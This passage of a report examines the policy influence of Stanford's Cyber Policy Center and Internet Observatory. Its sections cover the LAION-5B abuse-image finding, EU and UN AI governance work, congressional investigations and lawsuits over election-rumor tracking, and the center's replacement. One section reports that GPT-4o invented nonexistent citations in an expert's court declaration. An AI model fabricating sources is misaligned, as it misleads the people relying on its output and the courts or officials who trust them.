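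Employees of Microsoft, Nvidia and DeepMind helped write the report, along with a specialist at the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The workshop therefore reached people who could put its advice into practice. Companies had an interest in the outcome here too, although the call for audits shows they did not keep out every unwelcome idea. The advice is so general, and so close to ordinary good practice in cybersecurity, that a later rule resembling it would be weak evidence of influence. The report states that its views are not necessarily those of the government.

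### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, by its chief technologist, David Thiel. Thiel (2023) reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion captioned links to images on the web, included child sexual abuse material. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, had trained their models on parts of the dataset. The nonprofit LAION, which had compiled it, changed its conduct within a day of the paper's publication.

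Thiel relied mainly on software that reduces an image to a digital fingerprint and compares it with child protection organizations' fingerprints of known abuse images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view abuse images. They reported the links to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which confirmed matches where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the researchers had counted 3,226 suspected instances and that outside organizations had validated 1,008 of them.

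LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, and published a cleaned version the following August. LAION (2024) credited the Observatory's report with prompting the withdrawal. The Canadian center and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation supplied lists of known material, and Thiel contributed further fingerprints. LAION used these to remove 2,236 links without opening any of them. The removed links included the 1,008 that the Observatory's study had validated.

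LAION described 2,236 as an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. But it is an upper bound only for images that the child protection organizations already knew about. Matching fingerprints can't reveal an image that nobody has reported, so the total could be higher.

LAION also complained about how the Observatory had handled the discovery. It learned of the report from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although it believed the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the organization responsible first, so that it can act before the public finds out. The complaint seems fair, since LAION acted as soon as it heard and could presumably have acted earlier. But according to 404 Media, LAION's leaders had discussed in public chats as far back as 2021 that their datasets might contain such material.

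Cleaning the dataset did not change the models that companies had already trained on the old version. Thiel praised LAION's improvements but also wanted those "tainted models" withdrawn from distribution, as ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported. The company Runway removed one of them, an older version of Stable Diffusion, the day before the cleaned dataset appeared. The Observatory had called it the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of old code, and a researcher at Berkeley had asked about the model days earlier, so the Observatory can claim at most part of the credit.

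The change at LAION itself is much easier to attribute, because LAION named the report as the cause when it withdrew the dataset and replaced it. This reaches the fourth stage of influence, in which an organization has done what it promised. LAION is a nonprofit, but its conduct matters as a company's would because companies build products on its data. Thiel worked at the Observatory, and Stanford's record of the report lists Jeff Hancock, by then the center's co-director, as head of the research team. HAI does not appear in that record.

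### Schaake on the UN advisory body

Schaake's influence came through official appointments. She served on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023 to advise on how countries should govern AI together. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), made seven main recommendations:

- an international scientific panel on AI
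- a regular dialogue between governments on AI policy
- an exchange for AI standards
- a network to build up countries' skills in AI
- a global fund for AI, to help countries that lack computing power and other resources
- a global framework for AI data
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

UN members committed to the first two proposals, the panel and the dialogue, in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement of the same month. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution establishing both, but it did not create the fund or the data framework. Two of the seven proposals therefore reached the third stage, adoption. The panel can assess evidence and the dialogue can bring governments together, but neither can impose binding rules on governments or companies.

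### The EU's code of practice

Schaake's work for the European Union was more closely tied to regulation. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. The act states these duties broadly, so the European Commission had outside experts draft a code of practice that describes how a company can meet them. Schaake chaired the fourth of the four working groups. The first draft (November 2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, March 2025) both list her in that role.

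Her group dealt with the governance of systemic risk, which in practice means how the developers of the most advanced models should organize themselves to prevent large-scale harm. Two other groups covered how to assess such risks and how to reduce them by technical means. The work of all three went into the final code's chapter on safety and security. On governance, the chapter commits a company to:

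- assign clear responsibility for systemic risks within the organization and provide the people and money to manage them
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, within two days if a model may have caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- refrain from retaliating against workers who give the AI Office information about systemic risks
- keep records of its safety work and, where necessary, publish summaries

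The European Commission received the final text of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on July 10, 2025. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote the code with contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including the companies it would cover.

Some members of the European Parliament thought the companies had gained too much. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, they alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. But one of them, Brando Benifei, said they had secured important protections for fundamental rights and copyright. If the allegation is right, the final code was weaker than the experts' draft and may have left out some of the work by Schaake's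 group.

Signing the code is voluntary. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies had signed by August 1, 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while Meta had refused, saying the code restricts innovation. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, to which Schaake's group contributed. Meta still had not signed, nor had large Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot.

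A company that does not sign the code must still obey the AI Act, but has to show in some other way that it does. The AI Office enforces the act rather than the code. The act's rules on general-purpose AI took effect in August 2025. Under the timetable the European Commission gave at the time, the office could enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models released before the rules took effect. The act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

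The code has reached at least the third stage, because companies have committed to it. It has reached the fourth if they are keeping those commitments, but a list of signatures can't show whether they are.

### Who deserves the credit?

Schaake was a fellow at both the center and HAI while she sat on the UN body, and she appears to have kept both posts while she worked on the code. Her work therefore counts as part of the center's record, but the center deserves only a small share of the credit. The Commission chose the chairs as independent experts after an open call, and they did not represent their employers. Her ten years in the European Parliament probably qualified her more than any Stanford title did. She was also one of 13 experts on the code, and no public source shows which wording was hers.

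HAI has at least as good a claim as the center. In June 2020 Schaake led a group of Stanford students and other contributors who sent the Commission recommendations on its early plans for AI regulation, and HAI published them. The center lists a July 2022 working paper, *Governing artificial intelligence in the public interest*, on its profile of her. A second Stanford scholar, Rishi Bommasani, was vice-chair of the code's group on transparency and is named with Oliver on the final chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. He had also written a brief for HAI with Schaake and others on how to govern openly available AI models. Stanford's AI researchers clearly had a say in the code, but more as individuals than through either institution.

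The center also offered advice under its own name. In 2024 it published Florence G'sell's *Regulating under Uncertainty*, a long survey of the options for governing generative AI. G'sell, a French law professor who led the center's program on emerging technologies, compared voluntary measures by companies with the approaches of the European Union, China, the United States and other governments. A survey like this can help officials who are starting from scratch, but it leaves few traces in the laws they write. Without a record of an official using it, the survey can't be counted even as advice that officials received.

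## Congressional investigations and the center's replacement, 2023 to 2026

Most of the center's scholars struggled to show that anyone had acted on their advice, but from 2023, Republicans in Congress accused the Stanford Internet Observatory of having too much influence over what Americans could post online. The accusation concerned the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked rumors about the 2020 election. The Observatory ran it with the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the analysis firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.

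### How the Election Integrity Partnership worked

The partnership looked only at claims about the voting process: wrong instructions on how to vote, attempts to scare people away from the polls, allegations of fraud and efforts to discredit the result. Typical rumors were about ballots in dumpsters and votes cast by the dead. Renée DiResta, the Observatory's research manager, helped lead the project. DiResta (2026), in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, describes a staff made up mostly of undergraduates. They worked in five steps:

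1. Detection: analysts searched social media for rumors, and outsiders sent tips. The outsiders included the Democratic National Committee, civil society groups, and state and local election officials, whose reports came through a nonprofit called the Center for Internet Security. The partnership also invited tips from the Republican National Committee.
2. Logging: an analyst opened a ticket, a case file in ordinary project management software.
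3. Assessment: analysts checked that the rumor concerned the election, then looked into where it had started, how far it had spread and whether it was true.
4. Referral: if a post seemed to break a platform's election rules in a significant way, the partnership sometimes shared the ticket with the platform. Some tickets recommended removing the post.
5. Decision: the platform applied its own rules.

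The partnership's final report, *The Long Fuse* (2021), counted 639 tickets within its scope. About 72% involved attempts to discredit the election result. Platforms took no action on 65% of the links the partnership sent them. They labeled 21%, removed 13% and put a warning screen in front of 1%.

Companies acted on roughly a third of the links. The partnership's effect was probably smaller, because platforms were also looking for such posts themselves. Facebook labeled one post hours before the partnership reported it.

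Critics often cite a much larger number, 22 million censored tweets. According to DiResta, this misreads the partnership's post-election count of all the tweets that had spread the most viral rumors. The partnership had not reported 22 million tweets to anyone.

### The House Judiciary Committee's charge

Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, became chairman of the House Judiciary Committee in January 2023. The committee subpoenaed Stanford's records that year and later published the partnership's tickets. In November 2023 it released a staff report, *The Weaponization of "Disinformation" Pseudo-Experts and Bureaucrats*, which accused the federal government of using universities to censor Americans. The House Judiciary Committee (2025) summarized the charge against the Observatory as "laundering government censorship requests to social media platforms".

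The committee's best evidence was a July 2020 email from Graham Brookie, who ran the Atlantic Council's lab. He told colleagues that the partners had just set up the partnership "at the request of DHS/CISA", meaning the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency. The tickets also showed that the partnership had passed on complaints from election officials, and that some of the reported posts were jokes, opinions or statements by prominent Republicans.

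The researchers gave a different account of the partnership's origins. *The Long Fuse* had traced the idea to Stanford students who noticed, while interning at the cybersecurity agency, that election officials had nobody to analyze rumors for them. The University of Washington's researchers said in 2023 that the agency had not founded, funded or controlled the partnership, and had not sent it posts to analyze. DiResta argues that the published tickets contain no government demands.

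Brookie's email is awkward for the researchers and suggests at the least that the agency encouraged them. But asking a group to study rumors is different from asking it to get particular posts removed. The committee has a stronger case about the election officials' tips, since the First Amendment also binds state and local officials. Even there, the platforms took no action on most of what they received, which is hard to reconcile with the word "laundering," since it implies that they received a government order disguised as research and felt they had to obey.

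### Murthy v. Missouri and Hines v. Stamos

The same dispute reached the courts in two cases. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five individuals sued federal officials for pressing platforms to remove posts. On July 4, 2023, Judge Terry Doughty of Louisiana restricted many officials' contacts with platforms. He also barred the officials from working with the Observatory and the partnership to have protected speech removed. An appeals court soon struck down that second restriction. Doughty wrote four times in his opinion that DiResta had described the partnership as designed to "get around" legal limits on the government, a statement she denies making.

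The Supreme Court overturned what remained of the order in June 2024, by six votes to three. As Tech Policy Press reported, the majority found no "concrete link" between the platforms' restrictions and government pressure, so the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. The justices did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment, and they did not rule on the Observatory's conduct because it was not a party. The three dissenters thought one plaintiff, Jill Hines, had shown enough to sue.

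Hines, a Louisiana activist against COVID-19 restrictions, also sued the researchers. In May 2023 she and Jim Hoft, who runs the website The Gateway Pundit, brought *Hines v. Stamos* against Stanford, Alex Stamos, DiResta and others. America First Legal, a group founded by Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, represented them. The suit covered the partnership and the Virality Project, a smaller effort that published briefings on rumors about COVID-19 vaccines.

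Doughty allowed the plaintiffs to collect evidence on whether his court could hear the case, but the evidence did not help them much. Hines appeared in one ticket because the Democratic National Committee had sent the partnership more than 200 webpages and posts, including one of hers. An analyst marked it as unrelated to the election. Facebook restricted her page a day after the submission, but there was no sign that anyone had told the company about her.

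Hoft's complaint had a better factual basis. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* (2026), an article highly critical of the suit, quotes Doughty's finding that 19 tickets involved The Gateway Pundit. Some included recommendations that platforms remove Hoft's posts, and the platforms' responses varied. But the evidence did not connect the researchers to Twitter's suspension of his account in February 2021, which came after the partnership had stopped monitoring.

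Doughty dismissed the case on July 1, 2026. Only Hines appealed, and the Fifth Circuit, widely regarded as the most conservative federal appeals court, ruled against her on November 24. The judges found that she had not shown her injury to be "fairly traceable to Stanford or Stamos" (quoted in DiResta, 2026, *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court*). Hines can still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

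Like *Murthy*, these rulings were about standing, so they did not establish that everything the partnership did was lawful. The evidence was also limited, because Hines's lawyers had never asked for the researchers' Slack or Zoom messages. Still, the plaintiffs had chosen the court and had years to look, and they did not find a case in which the partnership got a platform to silence them.

### Why the Observatory ended

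The Observatory broke up long before the researchers won in court. Stamos left as director in November 2023, and Stanford did not renew DiResta's contract in 2024. On June 13, 2024, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that the university was dismantling the program.

Stanford disputed this, saying that the Observatory's work would continue under new leadership. A few days later, it said that the founding grants were running out and that it was looking for new funding. This explanation is plausible, since the Observatory had opened in 2019 with a $5 million gift. The university also said it was deeply concerned about lawsuits and congressional investigations that "chill freedom of inquiry", but it did not cite them as the reason for the cuts.

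DiResta writes that she lost her job because of the attacks, and that Stanford shut the Observatory down because of the combined pressure of lawsuits, subpoenas and politics. She credits the university with spending millions of dollars on the legal defense but faults it for not answering the accusations in public. Platformer reported that the political pressure had also worn on Stamos. The Washington Post speculated about another possible motive, that Stanford did not want to alienate conservative donors.

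Money and politics are hard to separate here. Stamos had been the Observatory's main fundraiser, so if the political pressure helped drive him out, it also made the grants harder to replace. DiResta knew the program from the inside, though she was also a defendant who had lost her job. Her account and Stanford's can both be true. No record of the university's deliberations is available, and one could show whether Stanford would have kept the Observatory open if it had had the funding.

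Stanford kept the Observatory's research on child safety, its *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* and its annual research conference, but ended the rapid tracking of election rumors that had led to the subpoenas.

### The September 2025 roundtable

Jordan turned to the center again a year later, this time over its contacts with foreign regulators. In September 2025 the center held a private roundtable at Stanford called "Compliance and Enforcement in a Rapidly Evolving Landscape". Officials from Australia, Britain, Brazil and the European Union took part. Julie Inman Grant, who heads eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, gave the keynote.

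In a committee letter to Inman Grant, Jordan put the event on September 25, but his footnotes date the agenda and attendee list September 24. The earlier date is more likely because it comes from the event's own documents. The time difference could explain the discrepancy, since an afternoon in California is already the next day in Australia.

On October 22, 2025, Jordan wrote to Jeff Hancock, the center's co-director. Public (2025), a news site that has long campaigned against what it calls the censorship industry, published the letter with an article on the roundtable. Public reported that Jordan demanded documents, emails, text messages and other information about the meeting and the center's alleged part in foreign censorship. Stanford does not appear to have responded publicly.

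Jordan expanded on his allegation when he wrote to Inman Grant on November 18. He argued that the roundtable "sought to facilitate cooperation with global censorship" by bringing together officials who had targeted American speech. His main example was a 2024 dispute in which Inman Grant ordered X, formerly Twitter, to take down footage of a stabbing in a Sydney church. X hid the posts from Australian users, but she went to court to have them removed worldwide, arguing that Australians could get around the block. She eventually dropped the case.

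That dispute raises a real question about how far one country's law should reach, but it happened more than a year before the roundtable and did not involve Stanford. Jordan's evidence about the roundtable itself was the agenda and the list of attendees. He quoted the organizers, who said the event's purpose was to discuss "compliance and enforcement of existing regulations". Enforcing those rules can affect American companies, and Jordan could reasonably ask what the officials had discussed. But nothing he quoted shows that they agreed on any action, let alone one against Americans' speech.

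He also objected to a formal tie between Stanford and eSafety. On September 25, the regulator announced that Hancock's Social Media Lab would lead an academic group to assess Australia's new minimum age for social media, which bars children under 16 from having accounts. Emails in the eSafety Commissioner's *Log 202 Document Set* (2026) show that the two sides were already in touch in May 2025, and include a schedule for a campus visit with an hour's discussion at the center, a tour and dinner. Such contact is ordinary for academics, but the advisory role matters for the center's record because a regulator had officially given it to the center's scholars. Their role was to evaluate a law that Australia had already passed. The center closed the same month the role was announced, so most of the work falls to its successor.

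ThePrint reported that a spokesperson for Inman Grant said eSafety was doing nothing to restrict what American companies showed to Americans. Inman Grant told an Australian Senate hearing that she rejected Jordan's description of her as a "zealot for global takedowns", according to SBS. On December 2 she declined to testify, writing that she was "not in a position to attend an interview". Jordan replied on December 30 that her trip to Stanford undermined this excuse. He gave her until January 13, 2026, and argued that courts can compel US citizens living abroad to testify. It is not clear whether she ever testified.

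During 2026 the committee concentrated on Europe. *Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe's Digital Regulations?* (Jahangir and Jackson, 2026) reports that one of the committee's publications on the Digital Services Act included unredacted correspondence that identified nearly 30 EU officials and civil society representatives. The Republicans lost the House in the November midterms, so from January 2027 Jordan will lead the committee's minority, without the chairman's power to issue subpoenas. Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat who has consistently opposed Jordan's investigations, will probably succeed him as chairman. The committee is therefore unlikely to pursue Stanford further, although the Trump administration could still press foreign regulators itself.

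### Hancock's court declaration

In his October letter, Jordan also brought up errors in Hancock's work as an expert witness. In 2024 Minnesota's attorney general hired Hancock to help defend a state law against using deepfakes to influence elections. His sworn declaration in the case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

Hancock said he had used OpenAI's GPT-4o while drafting. He had left himself notes to add citations, and the model filled in invented ones that he failed to catch. He apologized, said he had not meant to mislead the court, and stood by the declaration's substance.

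Judge Laura Provinzino excluded Hancock's declaration in January 2025 and refused to let the state file a corrected version. She held that he should have checked the AI's output and that the false citations had destroyed his credibility with the court, though she did not object to his using AI for research. She also noted the irony of an expert on AI and misinformation making this mistake. The lapse was serious because Hancock's influence depended on officials trusting his evidence. It has no bearing on what happened at the roundtable or on the Observatory's work in 2020, which Hancock did not lead.

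### The Tech Impact and Policy Center

Stanford had already replaced the Cyber Policy Center when Jordan wrote to Hancock, so his letter cannot have caused the change. The earlier investigations and lawsuits could have contributed, but no public evidence shows that they did. The new Tech Impact and Policy Center has a different purpose. Its stated mission is to turn research into practical benefits for "human agency and well-being in the era of social media and AI". Hancock is its founding director. One of its four programs teaches people to understand AI and digital media. The others study young people and their phones, what AI means for social science, and how social media could be redesigned.

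These subjects are close to those Hancock's Social Media Lab studies. The new center also kept the annual conference and the journal. It helps run a consortium for teaching trust and safety, the field of preventing abuse on online services.

The new center has no program on cybersecurity, international competition over technology or platform law. Andrew Grotto's and Daphne Keller's programs had covered those subjects, on which the old center had dealt most directly with government. The new center still aims to influence policy, but it lists policies alongside partnerships and tools as ways to improve daily life.

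The Cyber Policy Center had been a joint initiative of Stanford Law School and FSI, but its successor describes itself only as part of FSI, so the law school seems to have dropped out. Of the two legal scholars behind the center's work on platform data, Nathaniel Persily remained a professor at the law school and Keller moved to its Program in Law, Science & Technology. It is unclear whether Grotto has a role in the new center.

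The Observatory's people had left for other jobs earlier. Stamos went to the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, and DiResta joined Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy. At least one colleague, Riana Pfefferkorn, became a policy fellow at HAI.
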